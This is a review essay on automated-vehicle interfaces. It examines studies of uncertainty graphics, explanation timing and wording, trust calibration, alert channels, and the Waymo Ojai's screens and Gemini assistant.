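The lines in the 2023 experiment changed colour as the forecast became less certain. Colley and colleagues chose that design based on earlier research and a test in which they showed 280 people a two-minute simulated ride. Twelve groups each saw a different design, which was a line, a double line or a widening cone, with or without colour and fading. A thirteenth group saw no graphics. None of the designs differed significantly from no graphics in trust, perceived safety or mental load. People understood somewhat less when a line faded out, and one participant thought the double line could be mistaken for headlights. Colley and colleagues write in the abstract that colour conveyed uncertainty best, but they conclude from this test that no design was clearly best. With about 20 people per group, the test could only have detected large differences between individual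 designs.

*Feeling Uncertain* (Krüger, Driessen and colleagues, 2020) describes two earlier displays that used a single symbol for the whole system. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed drivers a confused face with open palms when the system was unsure. Trust and awareness rose, and drivers had more time to spare when they took over. Helldin and others used seven bars, like a phone's signal strength. Their drivers took over faster but trusted the car less. Neither symbol shows what the car is unsure about, such as the rain, the lane markings or the lorry ahead.

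Another drawback of symbols is that people have to look at them. Krüger and colleagues instead tested a belt with 16 small vibrating motors on 14 people, 13 of them men, in a driving simulator. The participants drove themselves, sometimes through a foggy tunnel. Six of the motors represented the left, centre and right lanes ahead and behind. When another vehicle was on course to collide within nine seconds, the motor for that direction began to vibrate, and its strength with *t* seconds to go was (9 − *t*)/9 of the maximum. A car 45 metres behind and closing at 10 metres per second would arrive in 4.5 seconds, so the belt would vibrate at half strength.

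When the simulated sensors could detect a vehicle coming from behind but not its lane, the vibration moved back and forth across the wearer's back between the two possible lanes, about once a second. It settled on one point when the sensors could identify the lane again. Participants understood the signal and used it when they needed it. The researchers measured acceptance, workload, gaze and how close the drivers came to a collision, but used no scale for trust or situation awareness. The belt is also a warning device for someone who can steer. A robotaxi passenger could not act on a warning about a lorry approaching from behind, and it might only worry them.

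A companion paper, also titled *Feeling Uncertain*, compared uncertain belt signals with a cautious version that gave no signal below a set level of confidence, and it reports better performance with the uncertain signals. Designers of animated street displays face the same choice, because the software must reach some level of confidence before it draws a pedestrian. Below that level, the display can show something vague or nothing at all, but showing nothing makes the road look clear.

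### Screen, head-up display or windscreen

Graphics can appear on an ordinary screen, on a head-up display or across the whole windscreen as augmented reality, where each marking appears over the object it refers to. Head-up displays vary widely in size. Colley and colleagues report that Volkswagen's measures 217 by 88 millimetres and one from Mercedes-Benz measures 1,750 by 873 millimetres.

With an overlay, the viewer doesn't have to match a drawing with the street. In the 2021 study's simulated rides, mental load on a 20-point scale was 7.36 with the tablet that marked moving objects and 5.70 with the windscreen version that showed the most. Adding signs made the tablet less usable but the windscreen version more usable, which the researchers attributed to the extra effort of matching the tablet with the street.

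Other comparisons did not find this advantage. *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) tested augmented reality, a head-up display and bands of light with 20 people in virtual reality. Every design raised trust, perceived safety and acceptance compared with no display. Few differences between the designs were significant, though 20 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. In *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving*, a miniature world modelled on Tesla's graphics raised trust more than any other design tested, while a human-like chauffeur on the screen did not differ significantly from the baseline. These results suggest that an ordinary animated view of the street provides much of the benefit.

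All of these participants watched videos or simulations. In *The influence of system transparency on trust*, Oliveira, Burns and colleagues (2020) put people in a moving vehicle, a slow automated pod without a steering wheel or pedals. Twenty-five employees of a large carmaker in Britain rode alone around a warehouse in Coventry, past cardboard pedestrians and projected shopfronts. Twice in each four-minute ride, a researcher stepped into the pod's path and it stopped for about eight seconds. The pod also swerved twice around another researcher playing a cyclist.

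Each participant tried four interfaces in random order. The simplest showed the weather, the time, the destination, the arrival time and a progress bar. The other three also showed hazards and marked the planned path with a yellow stripe, which bent before the car swerved and ended short of a pedestrian before the car stopped. One showed these in an animated view from above and another on live camera footage, both on a 14-inch screen. The fourth used a 42-inch transparent display in place of the windscreen and left a clear patch around each hazard.

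Participants clearly preferred the windscreen and the animation. Trust was significantly higher with these two than before the trial, but part of that rise may come from having completed a safe ride. Some participants doubted they would want the information all the time, and some felt motion sick with the more engaging displays. The pod followed a fixed route while software played matching animations, so the display was never wrong, and the experiment does not show how people would react to one that loses track of pedestrians.

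Oliveira and colleagues aligned the windscreen graphics for one person sitting in the centre. Anyone sitting elsewhere would have seen the highlight out of line with the pedestrian, which is awkward for a robotaxi with passengers on both sides of the back seat.

### After several rides

Jansen and colleagues studied how passengers' responses change with repeated use. Fifty people in the United States watched an eight-minute city ride every morning and evening for three days, with coloured objects and icons showing pedestrians' intentions. Trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to +3. Situation awareness and mental load stayed about the same.

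These results fit the 2023 experiment better than the 2021 one, because people came to trust the car more without feeling better informed. Jansen and colleagues link the rise in trust to the graphics, but no group watched the rides without them, so six uneventful journeys might have raised trust on their own.

In the 2026 study of 74 people described earlier, Colley and colleagues found better ratings when software kept adjusting the graphics to each person. Comments from Jansen's participants are consistent with this. Some asked to turn the level of detail up or down, and others wanted to see the path and upcoming turns or braking. The 2026 paper also cites research in real vehicles where showing detected objects and the planned path improved usefulness and user experience. The recent studies therefore support a simple display that people can adjust, but they do not settle whether graphics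 bring trust closer to what a car can do. As the 2023 paper acknowledges, testing that would require measuring the car's ability and comparing better and worse cars.

### When the picture is wrong

Of the 50 people in the three-day study, 25 left comments, and ten of those criticised mistakes in the graphics. The software had marked a statue as a person and street lights at night as signs, and it had marked a moped rider only at the last moment. Labels above pedestrians changed so fast that one participant could not tell whether a man was crossing. Another participant reported headaches.

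None of these mistakes affected the driving, because the researchers had run recognition software over finished videos of smooth rides. Participants still took the bad graphics as evidence that the car itself was bad. Passengers could misjudge a real automated car in the same way if its display used only the camera while its driving system also used lidar and radar. Jansen and colleagues cite an experiment by Woide and others in which a view of detected vehicles built trust only when people could check it against the road, and phantom vehicles undermined that trust.

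In 2021, Colley and colleagues deliberately left the flicker in to show how reliable the recognition was. Jansen and colleagues also argue that riders' dislike of visible uncertainty is no reason to hide it. But passengers can learn little about whether the car will brake from a label that flickers for half a second, and they can't act on it. A steady picture that still marked objects whose recognition remained uncertain would keep most of the useful information, but none of these experiments tested this.

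Missed objects are harder to notice than wrong ones. One participant saw that the software "missed a handful of people at a bus stop" because the colouring lay directly over the video and the participant had nothing else to watch. A separate screen would show the street without those people. A viewer would have to see them through the window, look down, find the matching place in the drawing and realise that it is empty. If this takes two seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels another 28 metres.

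The problem is most serious for a driver who has to supervise. Carsten and Martens examined the display of a Tesla Model S with software version 8.1, which showed details such as the type of lane marking and the vehicle beyond the one in front. Lane lines appeared in colour when the car had detected them and in grey or white when it had not. Carsten and Martens argue that most drivers will not look for such signs because they assume a system works once it is on. They considered the display more suitable for Levels 3 and 4, since a supervising driver would have to look away from the road to spot what was missing.

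Tesla has since added pedestrians, traffic lights and the planned path to its display. These additions make the display more informative but give a supervising driver more to look at. The display is better suited to a fallback driver, who may look away from the road anyway and can glance at it to see what lies ahead.

A Waymo passenger has no driving duties for the screen to distract her from, and its picture of nearby road users and the route ahead may make her more comfortable. But if she sees a man on the kerb who is not on the screen, she can't brake, and she can't tell whether the software failed to detect him, detected him with too little confidence to display him, or left him out to keep the picture simple.

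## Explaining the car's actions so that trust matches its ability

An animated street view can show passengers that the car has detected a man on the kerb, but they still have to guess whether he is why it is slowing down. A short sentence, spoken or on a screen, can tell them. Most people who design such explanations hope to increase trust, whereas Carsten and Martens aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the car's ability, which sometimes requires trust to fall.

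One definition of trust in automation is confidence that the system will do what the driver expects, with some benefit to the driver. An interface can therefore raise or lower trust by changing what people expect. Explaining an unexpected stop can make an apparent fault look like ordinary caution, and warning that rain is hiding the lane markings can make a smooth ride seem less secure.

### What a mismatch costs

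Suppose a car can handle 80 out of 100 situations and its occupant relies on it in 95. She then relies on it in at least 15 situations that it can't handle. If the car can handle 95 and she relies on it in 80, she does without it in at least 15 situations that it could have handled.

For a fallback driver, overtrust is most dangerous when the car fails to recognise that it cannot handle a situation. The car then issues no takeover request, and she may be watching a film while the car drifts out of its lane. If she undertrusts the car, she keeps watching the road or takes the wheel when she could have been reading, and so loses the main benefit of Level 3.

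A passenger can't take over the driving, so relying on the car mostly means choosing to ride in it. A passenger who trusts a robotaxi too much may choose it in a storm it can't drive through and end up stopped on an elevated road, or she may leave her seat belt off. One who trusts it too little pays for a taxi with a driver or spends the ride tensely watching the traffic.

Trust can be poorly calibrated even when a person relies on the car in exactly as many situations as it can handle. If the car can handle 80 of 100 situations, someone who relies on it in 80 may have picked the wrong ones, including, in the worst case, all 20 that it can't handle. A claim that the car is "95% reliable" is therefore little use to a fallback driver, who needs to know whether it can handle the stretch of road ahead.

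### Trust without explanations

People also adjust their trust by watching how a car drives. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 drivers in a Level 3 simulator for three drives of about 15 minutes each on the same motorway, with YouTube on a tablet. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. In the second, it rained heavily, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the drivers believed that half their pay depended on how the drive went.

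Average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 out of 7. Drivers took control an average of 3.3 times instead of 1.3 and spent 27% of the time looking at the video instead of 42%. They reacted sensibly to a riskier drive although nobody had told them the system's limits. The rain, the drifting and the money were combined, so it is unclear from this experiment which mattered most.

In the third drive, the car swerved into the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. Half the drivers experienced this early in the drive and half late. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant. In the early group, trust was rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it eventually recovered fully.

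Ebinger and colleagues suggest that interfaces should help drivers regain trust, because a driver who distrusts a car that is working again loses its benefits. But these drivers had watched the car leave its lane twice without learning why. They were right to trust it again if a faulty sensor had started working, but not if the same stretch of road would cause the same swerve the next day. They couldn't know which was true from the driving alone, but they could have learned it from an accurate explanation.

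### What the car is doing, or why

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) is the classic experiment on the content of explanations. In it, 64 students drove a 12-kilometre simulated course in a car that braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker but left the rest of the driving to them. About a second before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking" (a "how" message), another heard "Obstacle ahead" (a "why" message), a third heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

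Students who heard a reason, with or without the action, accepted the car more, giving it an average score of 24.3, compared with 21.4 for the others, on an index built from four ten-point ratings such as "reliable" and "helpful". Those who heard only the action, "Car is braking", drove off the edge of the road most often, 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both the action and the reason did so least, 1.06 times, but also reported the most negative feelings. Koo and colleagues suspect that hearing only the action made drivers feel the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully, and that hearing both gave them too much to process at once.

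Only one of the six driving measures, road-edge excursions, showed a significant effect, while measures such as collisions, speeding and missed stop signs did not. The finding that the full message is safest therefore rests on one measure in a group of young students.

In addition, the people in the experiment were steering. Robotaxi passengers can't drift off the road, so for them the main results are that people liked hearing the reason and disliked the longer message. Passengers can already feel the car braking, so announcing an action is more useful when they can't feel it yet, for example before a lane change or a new route.

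### Seven seconds before or one second after

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, studied the timing of explanations with 32 people in a simulated Level 4 car that never needed them to drive. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, and on each drive the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as stopping for a police vehicle. On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On another, a voice explained each action seven seconds before the car took it, and on another, within one second afterwards. On the remaining drive, the voice explained the action in advance and then asked for permission.

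People trusted the car significantly more when it explained an action beforehand than when it explained afterwards, gave no explanation or asked for permission. When Du and colleagues averaged the ratings for early and late explanations, trust was no higher than with no explanation. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers* that explanations promote trust "only if they are given before the car takes actions".

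The drives used different events, so some of the difference may come from the events. Explanations had no significant effect on anxiety, but anxiety averaged only 2.59 out of 7 across all four drives, so there was little room to reduce it. Another experiment by Koo and others, published in 2016, found that advance alerts reduced anxiety. Its participants were still involved in controlling the car, which may have given them more to be anxious about.

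People rated the car that asked for permission as less intelligent than the car that explained its actions in advance, although they ranked the two about equally when ordering the four drives by trust. One of the questions was whether to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle, which shouldn't depend on a passenger's preference. Deng and He's most frequent robotaxi rider wanted the car to ask him about an alternative route, which a passenger can sensibly choose. It seems better for the car to ask about the route and only explain its manoeuvres.

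A car often cannot give seven seconds' notice. At 50 km/h it covers about 97 metres in that time, and a cyclist who swerves in front of it gives far less warning. If the car then brakes hard, it can explain why only afterwards. A late explanation can still be worthwhile, because Körber and others found in 2018 that explaining a takeover request afterwards improved drivers' understanding of the reasons for it. Their trust did not rise significantly, but an explanation can be useful without raising trust.

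### How much detail

A car can announce that it is stopping for a "road user" or for a "cyclist". The second is more informative but can also be wrong. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) and *A Transparency Paradox?* (the same group, 2024) report the same experiment, in which 39 people each took three virtual reality rides of roughly four to five minutes. During the rides, a voice named things ahead and gave reasons for the car's actions.

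On one ride the voice used only general words, calling pedestrians "road users", everything from a bicycle to a car a "vehicle", and a traffic light a "traffic sign". On the other two rides it used specific words, which exposed mistakes such as calling a car a van. None of the mistakes affected the driving. The table gives average ratings out of 7.

| Explanations | Number wrong | Felt safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over |
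|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Mistakes hidden by the wording | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Participants felt about as safe and as anxious with general explanations as with specific ones that were mostly correct. According to the summary of the 2024 paper, general explanations lowered feelings of safety, but the difference between the scores (4.89 and 4.93) was not significant. The 2023 paper attributes positive effects to both kinds, but the experiment couldn't establish this because nobody rode without explanations.

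The wish to take over is harder to interpret. In the 2023 paper, which compares only the first two rides, specific explanations significantly increased it. In the 2024 analysis of all three rides, the significant difference Omeiza and colleagues report is between the ride with general explanations and the one where half the explanations were wrong. They suggest that people who understand the car's reasoning can compare it with what they would have done. One participant wrote that some of the car's decisions did not match their own and made them want control. More detail could therefore cause some frustration for a passenger without a steering wheel.

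Frequent mistakes had a clearer effect. Anxiety rose by more than a point, and participants pressed a button to report feeling confused, anxious or unsafe an average of 4.9 times, compared with 1.6 times when one explanation was wrong. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but kept checking that the car was making the right decisions. Another was slightly anxious but still "felt safe in the vehicle".

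The general wording also led some participants to doubt the car, because they found "traffic sign" an odd term for a traffic light. A sensible compromise would be to use the most specific term the software has high confidence in, such as "cyclist", and a general one like "someone crossing" when its confidence is lower. That would avoid most false statements, but Omeiza and colleagues did not test it.

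### Wrong explanations of good driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested mistakes on a larger scale. They showed 232 people in the United States simulated driving videos of 10 to 30 seconds, including a pedestrian jumping into the road and a flat tyre at speed. Each person saw nine scenes, each in three versions with the same driving but different explanations. The table shows the explanations for a car braking for a pedestrian and the average ratings across all scenes, out of 10.

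| Explanation | Comfort relying on the car | Share who would rely on the car | Satisfaction with the explanation | Confidence in its driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." | 4.59 | 36.5% | 6.38 | 5.16 |
| Wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." | 3.48 | 24.3% | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Wrong action and reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." | 2.71 | 16.0% | 2.20 | 2.84 |

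Giving a wrong reason did more harm than the added error of misstating the action. Confidence in the car's driving also fell, although people had just watched it drive well. When the wrongly stated action would have caused a crash, satisfaction and confidence dropped by nearly another half point. In the Ulm group's 2023 recording, added graphics had raised ratings of identical driving, so an interface can change people's view of the driving in either direction.

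Kaufman and colleagues call the fall in confidence surprising, but it may be rational. A car that announces a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may have poor perception, and a viewer who has seen only one short video has little else to judge it by. As with flawed graphics, though, viewers are justified in doubting the car's perception only if the mistake comes from the driving software itself.

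The participants were young, averaging 23.6 years old. They saw correct and incorrect versions of the same scenes, which makes errors easier to notice than on a real ride. Even with correct explanations, only about a third would have left the driving to the car. Participants were less willing to do so in scenes they considered dangerous and more willing in scenes they considered difficult to drive. The separate effects of perceived danger and difficulty are uncertain because people tended to rate the same scenes as both dangerous and difficult.

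### Ordinary and surprising manoeuvres

*Information vs situation* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025) helps to show when an explanation is worth giving. Participants in a small workshop first designed two interfaces. Some wanted little more than a navigation screen and a message in an emergency, while others wanted to see everything the car was processing and what it would do next. The researchers then showed each of 206 online participants one of the two interfaces in two illustrated stories of three scenes each.

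In one story, the car slows to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school appears from behind some trees. In the other, a car cuts in dangerously on a motorway. The two interfaces produced similar trust and comfort in the opening scenes. On the suburban street, trust and comfort were higher with the fuller interface only when the car slowed. On the motorway, trust fell less with the fuller interface after the other car cut in. These effects were small to moderate.

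The suburban street is the clearest case for an explanation, because the car has information that its occupant can't get by looking out of the window. This matches what the robotaxi riders in Deng and He's study asked for, although the participants in Tanevska's study read a story and looked at still images.

The effect of explanations on trust can depend on how much risk people perceive. Tanevska and colleagues summarise an experiment by Ha and others that compared no explanation, a simple explanation and one that attributed the car's action to a cause. When people perceived little risk, the causal explanation produced the highest trust and no explanation the lowest. When they perceived high risk, the order reversed. A causal explanation of a near miss may make the danger more vivid, which is a reason to keep the message short during the event and offer details afterwards on request.

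### Explanations written by language models

The voice on Omeiza's rides used templates to explain the car's actions. A model made of decision trees and trained on labelled driving data predicted what the car would do. If the prediction was right, the software traced the branch that had led to it and put the most important conditions into a sentence such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane." Otherwise, it used fixed rules and the simulator's perfect record of the scene. The researchers then edited the wording and timing. A real car has no such record, and templates can't answer a passenger's question.

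*What's Happening* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with a view from above, a map and a text display in a simulated car. They instructed GPT-4 to stay silent while the car drives steadily, give the action before an ordinary turn or lane change, and give both the action and the reason in an emergency, as in "Pedestrian ahead, stop and wait." Passengers can also ask questions, such as where they are, and hear a spoken answer.

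Luo and colleagues report that trust rose by over 8% on average across ordinary driving, low visibility and emergency braking, and by over 30% in ordinary driving. If the three conditions started from similar levels and counted equally, trust must have stayed flat or fallen slightly in the other two. That would fit Ha's result that explanations help less when people feel at risk. The system also added a map and a view from above, so the gain can't be credited to the language model alone.

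*Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025) describes a test in which people rated their trust before and after reading a model's answers about driving scenarios, including one in which a car overturned after meeting an obstacle. The test measures how convincing the answers are to a reader with time to think, a situation quite different from riding in a moving car.

Explanations can also be wrong. In *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked a model to describe four driving scenes and then answer questions about causes and alternatives. It answered correctly for three scenes, but for the other it gave a wrong explanation and couldn't justify it when questioned. Four scenes are too few to estimate an error rate, and newer models would probably do better.

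Even a better model would leave the main difficulty, which is that a model that sees the same street as the driving software can give a plausible reason for braking without access to the actual one. In Luo's design, the driving system supplies information about the surroundings and about the car's speed, braking and changes of direction, but this is not the same as supplying the planner's reason. If the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there while a pedestrian is standing nearby, the model might give the pedestrian as the reason, and the passenger would trust the car more after an error.

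### From trust to use

Carmakers care about trust largely because they expect people to be more likely to use cars they trust. In the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989, people's intention to use a technology depends on how useful and how easy to use they believe it to be. Ease of use also acts indirectly, because something easy to use seems more useful. Intention then leads to actual use. Researchers who study automated cars commonly add trust as another influence on intention.

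To test such a model, researchers usually ask people about these beliefs and their intentions in one questionnaire and estimate how strongly the answers are related. A strong link between trust and intention shows that people who say they trust the car also tend to say they would use it, but not that a new display would lead more people to use it.

The Autonomous Vehicle Acceptance Model, a 26-item questionnaire, adapts these general models to cars. Omeiza and colleagues took their questions on safety and anxiety from it, and Kaufman and colleagues adapted one on confidence in the car's driving. Much of the evidence on explanations therefore consists of scores for beliefs that are supposed to lead people to use the cars.

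People may expect self-driving vehicles to improve safety and still not fully trust them. Oetermann, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2022), in *EMMI*, cite a German survey in which 60% of respondents expected this improvement, but 89% had reservations about the vehicles.

People's predictions about their own trust and behavior also need checking. In a survey by Luo and colleagues, 27 of 30 respondents thought they would trust a car more if it explained its actions. In Du's experiment, explanations made no significant difference overall, and only the early ones helped. Carsten and Martens describe a simulator study by Miller and others in which many people intervened after saying in a questionnaire that the car could cope, while some who had said it couldn't did nothing.

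The evidence that a better interface changes willingness to ride is weak. Tanevska and colleagues asked 206 participants what they would do in each of six scenes and used the answers to rate the level of automation they would allow, from 0 to 3. The fuller interface raised this level significantly in only one scene, when the car slowed for the hidden school. The situation affected the level far more than the interface did. Tanevska and colleagues also cite a virtual reality experiment in which people who had used a more informative interface were more willing to try a real automated car. Both results are based on what people said they would do.

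Ebinger's drivers did take over more often and watch the video less, but they were responding to the rain and the swerving, since the interface stayed the same. None of these experiments counted real rides. A robotaxi operator could do so by giving explanations in only some cars and comparing how many riders from each group book again.

### The objection that such interfaces persuade

An interface designed to raise trust, and judged by how much trust rises, may be closer to advertising than to information. Researchers in the EMMI project openly aim to increase trust in the car with an animated "empathic" assistant that would recognise a passenger's emotions and respond to them. They also write that trust should reach an appropriate level, but a friendly face that reassures a nervous passenger does not show whether the car's sensors work in fog.

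Omeiza and colleagues did not include a ride without explanations. They justify this partly by citing research in which even "placebo" explanations, which contain no useful information, had positive effects. If such explanations can raise trust, then a rise in trust is poor evidence that passengers have learned anything.

A defender of explanations can reply that accurate ones are poorly suited to persuasion because they show the car's weaknesses as well as its strengths, and so can also lower trust. Helldin's drivers trusted the car less when bars showed its confidence level. Omeiza's passengers became more anxious when the specific wording exposed many mistakes, which a purely reassuring interface would have hidden.

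This reply only partly succeeds. The experiments by Omeiza and Kaufman show that explanations can lower trust, which is necessary for calibration but not enough. The car drove well throughout these experiments, so trust did not fall because the driving got worse. In Ebinger's experiment, trust fell when the driving got worse and recovered when it improved, but the car gave no explanations.

The two sides could settle much of their disagreement by testing the same explanations in a more capable car and a less capable one. Suppose that without explanations people rate their trust at 4 out of 7 in both cars. If explanations raise trust to 5 in both, they have persuaded people to trust the cars more without helping them tell the two apart. If trust rises to 5 in the more capable car and falls to 3 in the other, people have learned something about how the cars differ.

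Explanations meant to raise trust do less harm to a passenger than to a fallback driver, who may look away at the wrong moment because a voice has reassured her. A passenger on a safe ride might even welcome some reassurance. But she also decides whether to book the car in heavy rain or send a child alone in it, and an operator who profits from the booking has a reason to keep her trust high. Explanations that matched her trust to the car's ability would sometimes persuade her to wait until the rain stopped.

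## Choosing screens, sounds, speech and layout

An accurate explanation helps passengers only if they notice it, and they can miss text on a screen while looking at a phone or a spoken message while wearing headphones. Designers have more practice at solving this problem for drivers. *Development and evaluation of passenger assistance system concepts to reduce passenger discomfort* points out that few interfaces exist specifically for passengers, and that most of those either entertain them or help them assist the driver.

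### Six ways to reach a passenger

| Channel | What it conveys well | Who misses it | When it annoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Details such as a map or an arrival time | Blind riders, sleepers, people looking at a phone | When it glares at night |
| Tone | That something needs attention now | Deaf riders, people with headphones | When it sounds often or its meaning is unclear |
| Speech | A reason or an instruction | Deaf riders, people with headphones, people who don't know the language | When it states the obvious or interrupts a call |
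| Ambient light | A state or a direction, at the edge of vision | Blind riders, sleepers, people sitting in strong sunlight | When it keeps pulsing or shines in the dark |
| Vibration | A prompt or a direction, privately | Anyone not touching the part that vibrates | When it is strong or frequent |
| The car's motion | Slowing, turning, pulling away | Hardly anyone who is awake | When it is sharp or makes people sick |

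A screen suits information that passengers may want at any moment, since they can look when they like and otherwise ignore it. A tone attracts attention at once but explains little. Volvo tested "intention" sounds that gave passengers about a second's notice that the car would accelerate, slow down or turn, according to Popular Science's *How self-driving vehicles of the future could curb carsickness*. Passengers have to learn what such sounds mean, and many robotaxi riders are on their first or second trip.

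Passengers can understand spoken messages without training, but everyone in the car has to listen to them. Reuten, Yunus and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory cues can mitigate car sickness on the road*, played back-seat riders a single word, such as "left" or "slow", before each manoeuvre. Riders described the announcements as intrusive and annoying, but they heard one roughly every ten seconds, far more often than most robotaxis would need to make them.

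Light strips inside the cabin can show passengers what the car is about to do without interrupting them. *The Influence of In-Vehicle Display Locations on Motion Sickness* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which such strips reduced motion sickness. Reuten and colleagues cite other work in which visual cues made sickness worse, so a light strip needs testing in a moving car before anyone relies on it for comfort.

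Vibration reaches one person without disturbing the others. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) reports that drivers recognised vibration patterns designed to stand for spoken warnings. But *Designing for Dignity while Driving* describes an experiment in which blind and low-vision passengers needed considerable effort to memorise vibration patterns. How easily people learn the patterns probably depends a good deal on how many there are and how naturally they match their meanings. Reuten's riders correctly identified all four seat vibrations after feeling each one once, and those vibrations had obvious meanings, such as the left thigh for a move to the left and the knees for speeding up.

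Blind and deaf passengers can also feel the car's motion, which designers can shape. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes for a red light at 2 metres per second squared stops in about 7 seconds and 48 metres. If it brakes half as hard, it needs about 14 seconds and 96 metres, so it has to start braking earlier and passengers feel sooner that it is responding to the light. However, passengers can't tell from the motion why the car is stopping on an empty road.

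### Several channels for urgent messages, few for routine ones

Using several channels lowers the chance that a passenger misses a message. Suppose that a screen message reaches 60% of passengers within a few seconds and a sound reaches 90%. If seeing and hearing the message were independent, only 4% would miss both. The real figure would be higher, because some passengers, such as those asleep with headphones on, would miss both for the same reason. Designers gain most by combining channels that fail for different reasons, such as a sound and a vibrating seat.

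Using several channels at once can also make a message feel more urgent and speed up people's responses, according to the review in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*. But its evidence on combining sound with a display is mixed. In one experiment the combination led people to look at the display for longer and take over early, and in another it made their decisions worse. An urgent message may work better if a tone attracts attention, a voice gives a short instruction, and the screen shows the same words for anyone who missed them.

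Another reason for restraint with routine messages is that they can far outnumber urgent ones. Suppose a 20-minute city ride includes 30 turns, lane changes and ordinary stops, and one emergency. If the car marks each of them with a tone, a voice and a flashing light, the passenger gets 31 similar alarms and may have stopped listening by the time of the emergency. Reuten and colleagues warn that cues for gentle movements could lead passengers to turn the whole system off.

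For messages that fall in between, such as a reminder to fasten a seat belt, a designer can start with an unobtrusive signal and add others only if the passenger doesn't respond, as the workshop groups in Ingolstadt did in the scenarios they invented. The reminder might start as an icon, followed by a chime after ten seconds and then a spoken sentence.

### The three screens of the Waymo Ojai

The Ojai is a van that Waymo designed for ride-hailing. *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reported in August that anyone could now book one in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The Ojai has a central screen and another in front of each passenger seat, according to *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (Gangwar, 2026).

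Waymo explains in *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* that what each screen shows depends on which seats have passengers and where somebody needs controls. A rider alone in the right rear seat gets full controls on the screen in front of her, while the other two screens may show a simplified view of the trip or a music player. She can also choose Calm Mode, which dims her screen and shows very little trip information.

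This layout relies on a person's seat being a good guide to what she needs. It usually is for a lone rider, who can change the temperature without reaching across the cabin. The layout works less well for a mother with a small child in the other seat, since she may want to control both screens. Two passengers also share one cabin temperature, and giving each of them controls does not settle who sets it.

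Waymo also assumes that most riders want to relax. Its description of a "lean-back" ride fits Carsten and Martens' view that a passenger needs little beyond journey information, and a dimmed screen suits someone who wants to sleep. A nervous rider may want more information, and Waymo's earlier screens let riders open the animated driving view. That option is as valuable to nervous riders as Calm Mode is to others.

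Calm Mode must hide only routine information to be safe. Waymo's announcement does not explain how the mode treats urgent messages. A sensible rule would be to turn the screen back on and play the message aloud, because a passenger who asked for a quiet ride still needs to notice an instruction to stay seated.

Li reports in *Gemini comes to Waymo for assistance and cabin controls* that the Ojai's buttons are much larger than those on the smaller screens of Waymo's Jaguar I-Pace cars, and that ride information stays in view while the passenger uses other controls. Both changes help in a moving vehicle, where a bump can make a passenger press the wrong button.

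On Waymo's earlier screens, a rider needed three taps to open the cabin controls, request a pull-over and confirm it. She could still cancel afterwards. The confirmation prevents a child or an accidental touch from stopping the car, but someone who is frightened or feels sick has to go through a menu. Baidu's cars in Wuhan had an overhead SOS button for calling an agent. A physical button has an advantage both for calling help and for stopping the car, because it stays in the same place whatever the screen is showing.

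### What the Gemini assistant can and can't answer

The Ojai also has a voice assistant based on Gemini, Google's AI model. It stays inactive until the passenger presses an icon, according to Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026). She can ask it to change the temperature, recommend a coffee shop, explain how Waymo's service works or give information about the journey. It can also pass on a request to pull over, but it cannot otherwise influence the car's movement or route. Waymo says the assistant has no access to real-time driving data.

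Suppose the car brakes hard and the passenger asks, "Why did we brake?" Gemini doesn't have the detections and predictions that led the driving system to brake, so it can only say that it lacks this information or explain in general terms why Waymo's cars brake. Any more specific answer would be a guess. In Kaufman's experiment, wrong explanations lowered people's confidence even when the car drove well, so saying that the information is missing is better than guessing.

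The separation has advantages, since a passenger can't use the assistant to make the van drive faster and a fault in the assistant can't affect the steering. But the robotaxi riders in Deng and He's study mostly wanted explanations for unusual events such as hard braking, and the assistant can't provide them.

Waymo could close this gap by having the driving system write a short record of each unusual manoeuvre, such as "braked for cyclist", which Gemini could read without having any control over the car. The answer would then come from the software that made the decision. This would work only when the driving system had one identifiable reason for the manoeuvre, and a company might hesitate to have its cars state the cause of an event that could end up in court.

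### The draft script for anxious riders

The researcher Jane Manchun Wong found instructions for an unreleased version of the assistant in the code of Waymo's mobile app and published them in December 2025. *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt* reproduces much of the text, which ran to more than 1,200 lines. Others also reported her discovery, including Gülen (2025) in *Waymo robotaxis may get Gemini AI in-car assistant*.

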